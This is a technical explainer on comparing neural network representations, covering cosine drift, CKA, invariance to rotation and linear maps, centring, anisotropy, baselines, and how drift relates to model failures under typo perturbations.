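# Measuring how similar neural network representations are: cosine drift, CKA and related indices

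## What is compared, and which differences should not count

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, applies weights set by training, and passes a new list on, until the last layer produces an output such as a label for an image or a probability for every possible next word. The numbers passed between layers are the network's activations. Researchers compare activations to follow a perturbation (a deliberate change to the input, the activations or the weights) through the later layers, to find which layers of one model resemble each other, or to ask whether two separately trained models have learned the same thing. A thousand inputs can yield four million numbers at a single layer of a language model, so researchers usually use a similarity index, a function that reduces the comparison of two sets of activations to one number.

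The meaning of a similarity score depends on which differences between representations the index ignores, and researchers don't agree on which ones it should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the widely used index linear CKA, calls the problem ill-defined for this reason.

### The activation matrix

When a network processes n inputs, a layer with p units produces p activations for each one. Stacking these as rows gives an n × p matrix X, in which each row holds the layer's activations for one input and each column holds one unit's activations across all the inputs. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs, and p is the layer's width. A different set of inputs gives a different matrix for the same layer.

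Image networks often produce a grid of numbers at each layer, which researchers flatten into a single row. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate vector for each one, so researchers must also choose what counts as an input. Kornblith and colleagues, working with translation models, used every token except the end-of-sentence markers from a 3,000-sentence development set (text kept apart from the training data), which gave them 75,804 rows. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) used only the last token of each text.

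Many indices require centred columns, which means subtracting each column's mean so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. For example, if a layer of two units has activations (3, 4) on one input and (3, 0) on another, the column means are 3 and 2, and the centred rows are (0, 2) and (0, −2). Raising the first unit's activation by 1 on both inputs would leave the centred rows unchanged. The drawback is that centring also removes any perturbation that adds the same vector to every row.

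Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the natural place to take X is the residual stream. This is a running vector, one per token, to which each layer adds its results. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, with the normalisation steps left out:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

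Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each position by itself. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the stream at layer ℓ equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers up to ℓ have added. The stream has the same width at every layer, which is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer open-weight model from Meta.

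### Shared and unshared coordinates

Suppose X holds the activations of one layer on clean inputs, and Y holds those of the same layer, in the same model, after a perturbation. The two matrices share coordinates, so column 17 is the same unit in both. It therefore makes sense to subtract row i of Y from row i of X, or to measure the angle between them. Cosine drift is one minus the cosine of that angle.

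When Y comes from another model, its column 17 has no particular connection with column 17 of X, because training from a different random start gives the units different roles in a different order. If the widths differ, the angle between two rows is undefined. But the matrices still share their inputs, since row i of each belongs to the same image or text. So we can check whether inputs 3 and 8 lie close together in both representations, and do the same for every other pair. The Gram matrix XXᵀ, which contains the inner products between all pairs of rows, is n × n whatever the width, so the Gram matrices of X and Y can be compared directly. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes comparisons of this kind as an implicit bridge between incompatible spaces, since each input's position is given by its distances from other inputs.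 The comparison is meaningful only if the rows of both matrices list the inputs in the same order.

### Two layers of one model

Two layers of the same residual stream fall between these cases. They seem to share coordinates because each layer adds its output to the stream, so whatever layer 5 added is still there at layer 6 unless layer 6 cancels it.

Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and therefore commutes with rotation. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, states a theorem from earlier work that if the residual stream is rotated and every weight matrix that reads from it or adds to it is adjusted to match, the model computes exactly the same function. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean over units, which singles out one direction in the space. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026)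 notes that this subtraction must be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices before the stream can be rotated. In both cases, the same rotation applies to the whole stream. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary between two models, but all layers within a model share it, so it does not affect the angle between vectors from different layers.

Whether a coordinate keeps its role from layer to layer is then an empirical question. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at 64 points, before each attention step and before each MLP. Across 1,000 texts, they correlated each unit's activation at one point with its activation at the next. Most units had correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlations rose with depth.

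In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the covariance matrices of the residual stream at different layers of Pythia 12B, a language model built for research. After they removed two outlier dimensions, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers increased, which they call representational drift. This drift makes intermediate layers harder to decode with the model's own output matrix, which gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Decoding worked much earlier when a trained affine map (a linear map plus a constant) first converted the layer to the final layer's coordinates. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss.

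The two findings are compatible, since 63 small steps can add up to a large change. The length of the vectors also changes. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) keeps only the direction of each state, because magnitude grows with depth and would otherwise obscure the content. It is therefore reasonable to compare neighbouring layers directly if the comparison ignores length. For layers far apart, it is safer to assume that they do not share coordinates.

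### Five changes that might not count

An index is invariant to a change in a representation if its value stays the same after the change. For comparisons between models, the value must stay the same even when we change X and Y in different ways. Five kinds of change recur in the literature. The table applies each to the two inputs used above, where x and y are the activations of the two units.

| Change | Rule | The two inputs become | Distance between them | Cosine between them |
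| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (x, y) | (3, 4) and (3, 0) | 4 | 0.60 |
| Permutation of units | (y, x) | (4, 3) and (0, 3) | 4 | 0.60 |
| Rotation | (−y, x) | (−4, 3) and (0, 3) | 4 | 0.60 |
| Uniform scaling | (2x, 2y) | (6, 8) and (6, 0) | 8 | 0.60 |
| Translation | (x + 1, y) | (4, 4) and (4, 0) | 4 | 0.71 |
| Invertible linear map | (x, y/4) | (3, 1) and (3, 0) | 1 | 0.95 |

"Rotation" here means any orthogonal transformation, including reflections, so every permutation of units is a rotation. Rotations and uniform scalings are special cases of invertible linear maps, which can stretch, squash and mix units in any way that can be undone. Translation is not a linear map, and centring removes it.

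In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) say that an index should be invariant to exactly those changes that the user regards as leaving a representation equivalent. Which changes these are depends on the case. For example, some word representations have axes with a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotation destroys that meaning, so an index for them should not be invariant to rotation.

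One way to decide which differences should not count is to ask which changes a network could absorb into its weights without altering its output. The answer varies within a single model, so no single invariance fits every place from which X might be taken. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) work this out for each part of a transformer in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Inside an MLP with the common GELU activation function, which acts on each unit separately, only permutations qualify. The residual stream allows rotation, and the projections inside an attention head allow any invertible map.

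### Why not ignore every linear map?

The argument for the broadest invariance, to any invertible linear transformation, is that the next layer's weights can compensate for the transformation. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), with weights W, constants β and an elementwise function σ. If we replace X by XA for some invertible matrix A, and W by A⁻¹W, the product XW is unchanged, and so is everything downstream. On this argument, an index should not distinguish X from XA, because the network works just as well with either. Raghu and colleagues argued along these lines in 2017.

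Kornblith and colleagues reply first with a theorem. Let X and Y be n × p matrices of rank n, which requires the width p to be at least n. If an index s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every Z and every invertible A, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z). So once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such an index gives the same value for every full-rank representation compared with a fixed Z, including that of an untrained network.

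To prove this, we add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same to Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation are XA = Y. An invertible map therefore always takes one representation exactly to the other, and by assumption such maps don't change the index. In the two-unit example, n = p = 2. The map that sends (x, y) to (y/4, x/3 − y/4) turns (3, 4) and (3, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and for any other pair of linearly independent vectors there is a map that produces it. With centred columns the rank is at most n − 1, so the same thing happens at any width of n − 1 or more.

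Comparing residual streams of 4,096 units with such an index is uninformative on 1,000 texts, or even on 4,000. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some image networks have layers with more units than there are examples in the training set, so even the full training set would be too small for the index.

More inputs would solve that problem but not their second objection, that the scale of different directions carries information. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns differently from different linear transformations of the same input. In the linear case, it learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. Scale also appears to be consistent between networks. When Kornblith and colleagues trained two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and plotted the test images along the two directions of greatest variation in an intermediate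 layer, the two plots looked alike. In translation transformers, they found a regular alternation between attention and feed-forward (MLP) sublayers that depends on the relative scale of the units. This pattern recurred across networks, and an index that ignores the scale of individual units could not show it.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues for invariance to rotation on the same grounds. An index has to ignore permutations, since the order of units is arbitrary, and invariance to rotation includes this. Rotation preserves all distances and inner products between inputs, so the theorem does not rule out invariance to it. And if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals. The paper assumes, without a separate argument, that an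 index should also ignore uniform scaling. It does not extend this to rescaling each unit separately, because any invertible matrix factors into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation, so an index that ignored both rotation and unit-by-unit rescaling would be invariant to every invertible linear map.

The argument against the broadest invariance is stronger than the argument for invariance to rotation. The argument about training assumes plain gradient descent, but large models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the axes. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates of the stream have special significance, contrary to the theory, and tentatively attributes this to Adam. An index invariant to rotation discards whatever information those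 coordinates carry. That loss may be acceptable when comparing two models, because nobody knows how their axes correspond, but it is unnecessary when comparing a clean and a perturbed run of one model, where the axes already match.

### The same outputs from different activations

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. A weaker definition, which is easier to test, requires this only for every input of interest. Functional equivalence is different from representational similarity. Comparing outputs requires none of the allowances above, because each output column has a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues note that two classifiers would count as identical under a permutation-invariant index even if one predicted "cat" with certainty wherever the other predicted "dog" with certainty.

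We can build the rotated transformer by grouping the units of the residual stream in pairs, applying the quarter turn from the table to each pair, and adjusting the weights to match. The outputs stay exactly the same, but every activation vector is now at a right angle to its original. A direct cosine between the two models would be 0 for every input, while an index invariant to rotation would give a perfect score.

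Three other techniques come closer to measuring function than a similarity index does. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's success shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with a reference value, usually the activation from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Model stitching, which Belrose and colleagues trace to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, joins the early layers of one frozen network to the late layers of another through a small trained map, and measures how well the combined network performs.

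## Cosine drift between clean and perturbed activations

For a clean and a perturbed run of the same model, cosine drift at layer ℓ is

drift(ℓ) = 1 − cos(h_clean, h_perturbed)

where h_clean and h_perturbed are the layer's activations for the two versions of one input. The cosine is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Drift is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at a right angle and 2 if they are opposite. Some papers report the cosine itself, or the angle in degrees.

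### The computation

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean version and on the perturbed version, and store the activations at each layer of interest.
2. Match the token positions, so that each clean vector has a perturbed counterpart.
3. Choose one token, or average the vectors of several tokens into one (mean pooling).
4. Compute the drift for each input at each layer.
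5. Average the drifts over the inputs, and report their spread.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted prompts, computes the cosine between the final-token activations of the clean and corrupted prompts at every fifth layer and at the last layer. The final token is convenient because the model predicts the next token from that position, and because every prompt has one, whatever its length.

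Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, average over tokens instead. They corrupted questions with typos, scanning errors, whitespace errors, switched capitals, speech-like misspellings and homophones, and plotted drift against depth for five models. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, drift was large in the early layers and had fallen by a fifth to three fifths by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, drift started small and grew with depth for every kind of error except homophones.

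### When the edit changes the tokens

A misspelt word may split into more tokens than the correct one. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg", which shifts every later word one position along in the perturbed prompt. Comparing activations at the same position after the typo then compares different words, and the drift mostly reflects this misalignment.

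One solution is to allow only edits that keep the token count. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured drift at a mistyped word this way, replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard only where the word kept the same number of tokens. This measurement therefore leaves out missing spaces and inserted letters. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrites source code in ways that change its tokens and compares the last token of each changed stretch, since that token's activation can depend on everything before it.

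Larger edits need an explicit alignment between token positions in the two prompts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) removes a 24-token instruction from a 166-token prompt, then matches the remaining sections by their headings and interpolates positions within each section. Drift is undefined for the removed tokens because they have no counterpart.

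Even with perfect alignment, the drift reflects both the misspelling and the new token boundaries it creates. The typo study controls for this with correctly spelled text in which a word is split differently, for example "young" into "y" and "oung". Subtracting the control's drift from the typo's drift would give a rough estimate of the misspelling's own effect.

Mean pooling avoids the need to match positions at all. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses it to compare prompts with their translations, which rarely have equal token counts. But a pooled cosine depends on length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain why with a simple model, in which each token's activation is a shared vector μ plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Averaging n tokens leaves μ intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. For two unrelated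 texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is then about

1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

and ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. In their synthetic test, ‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1 and d = 4,096, so ρ is about 41. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens, and 0.55 if one of them has only 30, although the content is noise in both cases.

Real models show the same effect, even though tokens in a real text aren't independent. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports results for the same 20,000 Reddit comments cut to different lengths. In the language model DeBERTa-v3, the mean cosine between different comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. In mpnet, a model trained to judge sentence similarity, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. So in many models we can't directly compare pooled drifts from short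 and long prompts, and an edit that changes a prompt's length can cause drift just by changing the length.

Pooling also gives more weight to vectors with larger norms. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), pooling over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, because the first token's activations were large enough to dominate the average. Excluding the first position solved this.

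### Averaging vectors and averaging cosines

The cosine between two averaged vectors can differ widely from the average of the separate cosines, in either direction. Take a prompt of two tokens:

| Clean tokens | Perturbed tokens | Mean drift of the two tokens | Drift of the pooled vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 10) | 0 | 0.80 |

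In the first row, both tokens turn by a right angle, but the changes cancel in the pooled vector. In the second row, the tokens change length without turning, which shifts the pooled vector's direction towards a different token. Drift averaged over tokens therefore measures how far a typical token turned, while drift between pooled vectors measures how far a summary of the whole text turned.

The procedure above computes the drift of each input before averaging. If we instead averaged the clean vectors and the perturbed vectors separately and took a single cosine between the two averages, changes that differ from input to input would largely cancel. A cosine between averages can still be useful for comparing groups. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, use one to compare programming languages with each other, and use the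 average over individual pairs to compare code with English.

### Perturbing activations and weights

The perturbation can also be applied inside the model while the input stays fixed. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) replaces the last token's activation at layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B with a random vector or with zeros, on 100 school-level maths problems. Before layer 26, the cosine with the untouched run is exactly 1. At layer 26, the random vector has a mean cosine of 0.001 with the original, as expected in a high-dimensional space. The cosine rises to 0.130 one layer later but is back at 0.001 by layer 35, so the later layers do not restore the original direction. For the zero vector, the paper lists a cosine of 0 at layer 26 by convention, because a vector of zeros has no direction.

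To measure the drift caused by a change to the weights, we run the original and altered models on the same clean inputs. Labiosa and colleagues did this with adapters, small trained additions to the weights of a few neighbouring layers. Drift was exactly zero before the adapted layers, then appeared there and in every later layer. Total drift was largest when the adapters were early in the network, which may be partly because an early change leaves more later layers to add to the total.

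Drift must be zero at every layer before the change and, in models with causal attention, at every token before it. This is a useful check on the code, because drift larger than rounding error at these points suggests a mistake, such as misaligned tokens.

### Angle, length and displacement

Cosine drift does not measure changes in length. If a perturbation doubles an activation vector, the drift is 0, although the vector has moved by a distance equal to its original length. In a model with RMSNorm, which rescales the copy of the residual stream that each layer takes as input, the next layer would compute the same output as before. But it would add that output to a stream twice as long, so the output would be half as large relative to the stream.

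It therefore makes sense to report two more numbers alongside drift. The norm ratio is the length of the perturbed vector divided by that of the clean one. The relative displacement is the distance between the two vectors, divided by the length of the clean one. If the lengths are a and b and the angle is θ, then

displacement² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ

When both vectors have the same length R, this simplifies to

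displacement = 2R sin(θ/2)

Rotating a vector of length R by 10° moves it by 0.17R, and rotating it by 30° moves it by 0.52R, three times as far. The cosines, 0.985 and 0.866, look much closer together. The drifts, 0.015 and 0.134, differ by a factor of nine, because drift is half the square of the relative displacement when the original and perturbed vectors have equal lengths. David and colleagues prefer to report angles for this reason. Angles stay roughly proportional to displacement over this range, and a linear probe's output can change by at most the displacement times the length of the probe's weight vector.

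Activations grow longer with depth, so displacement needs to be divided by the length of the clean vector. In the random-vector experiment in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, displacement nearly quadruples, from 121.8 at layer 26 to 466.7 at layer 35, but the clean vector's length also grows, from 86.2 to 309.2. Relative displacement therefore rises only from 1.41, the value the formula gives for a right angle, to 1.51.

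Cosine drift and raw distance can rank two measurements in opposite orders. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) drew text on images and recorded how the activations of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B changed. At the last token before an open-ended answer, the mean drift was 0.134 and the mean distance was 1,027. For the pooled tokens of a freely generated answer to a multiple-choice question, the mean drift was higher, at 0.180, but the mean distance was lower, at 484, probably because the pooled vectors had smaller norms.

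Some evidence suggests that the length of activation vectors carries information that cosine misses. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer is correct from how far its activations move between layers and between tokens. Scores based on distance worked much better than scores based on cosine for the Qwen3 models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine was sometimes as good or better, so neither measure can safely replace the other.

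### The shared offset

Suppose the activations of all inputs at some layer share a large component. Two unrelated inputs might have the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their inner product is 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or 0.990, although they share only the first coordinate. If the mean over a large set of inputs is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

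A perturbation that turned the first activation into the second would replace everything specific to the input, but the drift would be only 0.010. Reversing the input-specific part, from (10, 1, 0) to (10, −1, 0), would give a drift of only 0.020. A drift close to zero may therefore mean that the perturbation did little or that the shared component is large.

Language models often have such an offset. Their activations crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions, which researchers call anisotropy. In three models of code, Diera and colleagues found that the mean cosine between 10,000 random pairs of programs was at least 0.74 at every layer and reached 0.98. The length of the mean vector was also at least 85% of the average length of the individual vectors, a figure that would be near zero if the directions were spread evenly. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability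 Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found mean cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 in multilingual models, at the layers where the languages overlapped most.

Other measurements are much lower, so a general figure for language models would be misleading. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the last hidden states of different prompts had a mean cosine of about 0.8 in a Pythia model but only about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models. The cosine also depends on where in the model the vectors come from. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. For ten unrelated sentences, its final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999, while its pooled outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453.

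Researchers disagree about why anisotropy arises and whether it is a defect. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) list several proposed causes, including the training objective, the way training treats rare tokens, and self-attention. They also cite work suggesting that concentration along a few directions may help models generalise. This debate matters little for measuring drift, because even if the shared component is useful to the model, it does not distinguish one input from another and it pushes every cosine towards 1.

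### Subtracting the mean

The usual remedy is to centre the activations before taking the cosine. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) centres them before computing any of its metrics, because the activations share a direction and a few of their coordinates are very large. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks a layer's average activation over time. Centring lowered the cosine between successive averages from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

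Activations can be centered before computing cosine drift by subtracting the clean mean from both the clean and perturbed versions, or by subtracting each condition's own mean. The first method keeps the whole effect of the perturbation, while the second keeps only the part that varies between inputs. For example, suppose the clean mean is (10, 0, 0), one input has the clean activation (10, 1, 0), and the perturbation adds (0, 0, 3) to every input. Subtracting the clean mean from both versions gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), with a drift of 0.68. Subtracting each condition's own mean gives (0, 1, 0) for both, with a drift of 0.

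Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, made the second choice. They adapted Gemma 2 2B to a classification task in several ways that leave its weights fixed. One was prefix tuning, which gives the attention at every layer some extra learned vectors. As a control, they padded the prompt to a matching length without optimising it for the task. The cosines with the original prompt's activations at layer 18 were:

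| Change to the prompt | Raw cosine | Centred cosine | Raw drift | Centred drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | 0.961 | 0.845 | 0.039 | 0.155 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.497 | 0.155 | 0.503 | 0.845 |

Centring each version on its own mean quadrupled the padding's drift, even though it also removes any shift common to all inputs. For padding, that shift made up about 48% of the mean squared displacement at layer 18 and about 95% at layer 6, so subtracting separate means at layer 6 would discard nearly all of the padding's effect. Subtracting the clean mean from both versions is the better default for measuring how far a perturbation moved the activations.

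The mean must also come from enough inputs. If we centre (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) on their own average, their cosine becomes −1, as it would for any two different vectors. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves more generally that if K vectors have equal lengths after centring on their own mean, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1).

Centring does not remove every artefact. When Liu and Shu centred the activations of their shortened comments, the cosine in DeBERTa-v3 no longer rose steadily with length. Instead, it fell from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40, then rose to 0.321 at 150, because very short and very long comments each occupied a separate region away from the overall mean. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation between the two from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered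 the correlations within each of the three types of group tested, which were the ones that mattered for the study.

Displacement, the distance between the clean and perturbed activations, avoids part of the problem because an offset shared by all activations doesn't affect it. The offset doesn't affect the typical distance between activations for unrelated inputs either, so we can divide displacement by that distance to normalize it.

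### Baselines

A drift of 0.01 could be trivial at one layer and large at another, so it needs a baseline. The most common baseline is the drift between unrelated inputs, measured at the same layer with the same method. Wani and colleagues found a mean drift of 0.228 between each original image and randomly chosen others. Shifting, cropping, scaling or rotating an image produced 4% to 9% as much drift, while drawing text on it produced 78% as much. These figures come from the pooled tokens of freely generated answers, so part of the 78% may reflect differences in the answers' wording.

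Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, build the baseline into the similarity itself. If s is the cosine of interest and μ is now the mean cosine between unrelated questions at that layer, their corrected similarity is

(s − μ) / (1 − μ)

The corrected similarity equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for a pair no more similar than unrelated questions. Subtracting it from 1 gives the drift divided by the baseline drift, (1 − s)/(1 − μ), which Wani and colleagues report as a percentage. The correction is sensitive to small changes in μ when μ is close to 1, because the denominator becomes tiny. With s = 0.990, for example, the corrected similarity is 0.50 if μ is 0.980 but 0.67 if μ is 0.970. Park and colleagues use uncorrected cosines when plotting individual layers, because the correction can exaggerate differences in the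 lower layers.

Without the correction, drift is also harder to compare across layers. Diera and colleagues measured the mean cosine between random programs in CodeLlama-7B, and it ranges from 0.74 to 0.97 across layers, so the baseline drift varies about ninefold. A raw drift curve could therefore rise or fall with depth only because the shared offset changes, which makes the two shapes that Labiosa and colleagues found harder to interpret.

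Baselines must also match the token position. David and colleagues placed typos in 100 prompts and measured the angle between clean and perturbed activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The mean angle at the mistyped token was between 43° and 56° across models and layers, a cosine drift of 0.27 to 0.44, while the length of the activation vectors hardly changed. Within about ten tokens, the angle fell below 15% of its value at the typo. Averaging over a long prompt would hide most of this local change.

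Their baseline is the angle between unrelated prompts at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. It was 34.6° at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. This is smaller than the angle at a typo, but it would be wrong to conclude that a typo changes the representation more than a change of topic does. Every prompt has the same end-of-turn token, whereas the typo changes the very token at which we measure. A fair baseline for the typo would compare different words in mid-sentence. At the end-of-turn token itself the comparison is sound, and there the edits had these effects:

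| Edit | Tokens from edit to reading point | Mean angle | Share of baseline angle | Share of baseline drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 10% | 1% |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 14% | 2% |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 23% | 5% |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 76% | 59% |

The last column converts the mean angles into cosine drifts. A neighbouring-key typo reaches 14% of the baseline in angle but 2% in cosine drift, so a percentage of baseline means little unless the scale is stated.

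A placebo is another useful comparison, alongside unrelated inputs. Aleksandrov and colleagues used padding, which changes the context without helping with the task. The padding made the model perform worse. It moved the activations less than any of the real adaptations did, but it still moved them, so some drift comes merely from changing the context.

Drift can also be measured with ranks instead of distances. *CDAE* (2026), a paper on making sentence representations robust to noise, compares each perturbed sentence with all the clean ones and counts how often the nearest is its own original. Ranks may be less sensitive to the shared offset. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods*, subtracting the mean changed a nearest-neighbour score by only 0.003 on average across 21 models. However, a rank cannot distinguish a small drift from a moderate one if the original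 is still the nearest clean sentence.

None of these baselines measures how much drift affects whatever uses the activations. David and colleagues found that ordinary typos can make probes less accurate even when the model still understands the request.

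## Whether cosine drift tracks changes in behaviour

Cosine drift carries some information about a model's behaviour, but how much depends on whether we compare layers, inputs, kinds of perturbation or models. For example, when typos make a model answer wrongly, the layer where activations drifted most is not reliably where the damage occurred, and the inputs that drifted most are not reliably the ones the model gets wrong.

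### The layer with the most drift

Labiosa and colleagues compared three ways of identifying the layer responsible for a failure: where drift is largest, where restoring the clean activations recovers the answer, and where a small trained adapter repairs the damage. They tested five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters on the six kinds of surface error described above, mostly using GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

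In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, later layers partly reduced the drift from early layers, while in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, drift accumulated with depth. Within the same family, drift accumulated more strongly in larger models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, mean drift in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 4.1.

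To find where in the model the failures arise, the researchers took problems that a model solved in the clean version and failed in the corrupted one. They replaced the activations at one layer with those from the clean version and counted how many answers became correct. As a check, they replaced the activations at all layers at once, which should correct nearly every answer. They treated a model's results as confirmed only if this corrected at least 80% of answers.

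| Model | Drift profile | Answers repaired by patching all layers | Correlation across layers between drift and patching recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5 | Absorbed | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accumulates | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | Accumulates | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accumulates | 67% | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Absorbed | 60% | +0.39 |

In the two confirmed models, patching worked best in roughly the first eight layers, and it recovered less at layers with more drift. The evidence for a negative relationship is weaker than these correlations suggest, because neighbouring layers have almost the same drift and recovery, so a model's 32 layers amount to only three to five independent observations. The paper's confidence intervals exclude zero (−0.98 to −0.45 for Llama-3), but intervals estimated from so few independent points are not very reliable.

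In Llama-3, drift also rises with depth while recovery falls, so the two would correlate negatively even if they were otherwise unrelated. Recovery probably falls partly because a clean activation at layer 20 can't correct what layers 1 to 19 computed from the corrupted text. The model keeps attending to those earlier results while it writes its solution. The Phi-3.5 result is harder to explain, because the paper describes both drift and recovery as high in the early layers. The correlation could still be strongly negative if drift drops sharply after the first layer and then climbs slowly.

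I would therefore not conclude that layers with little drift matter more.

 The safer reading is that the layer with the most drift is not where restoring clean activations helps most.

The adapter results give a third answer. Each adapter covered about five neighbouring layers and was trained on corrupted problems paired with clean solutions. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on corrupted problems for the three models with interpretable results.

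| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| Deepest window | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

The worst windows lay between these rows, at layers 10–14 in Phi-3.5 (−5.3) and 8–11 in Qwen (−7.8). Labiosa and colleagues advise against placing adapters at the layers that drift or patching identifies. Their numbers fit a simpler rule of adapting the deepest layers. In Llama-3 and Qwen, the deepest layers have the most drift, yet adapters did the least harm there. In Phi-3.5, the early layers identified by patching were not the worst places for an adapter. Across layers, drift correlated with the benefit of an adapter at −0.55 in Phi-3.5 and +0.63 in Llama-3, so drift can't guide placement unless the model's profile is known.

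### The inputs with the most drift

Drift can also be compared between inputs at a fixed layer. In Phi-3.5, for most kinds of error, drift through layer 14 was about the same for problems the model went on to fail as for those it still solved. By layers 28 to 32, the means of the two groups differed by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, or about 0.9 for homophones.

The AUC is a more intuitive scale. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If drift is roughly normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a difference of 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations gives an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66.

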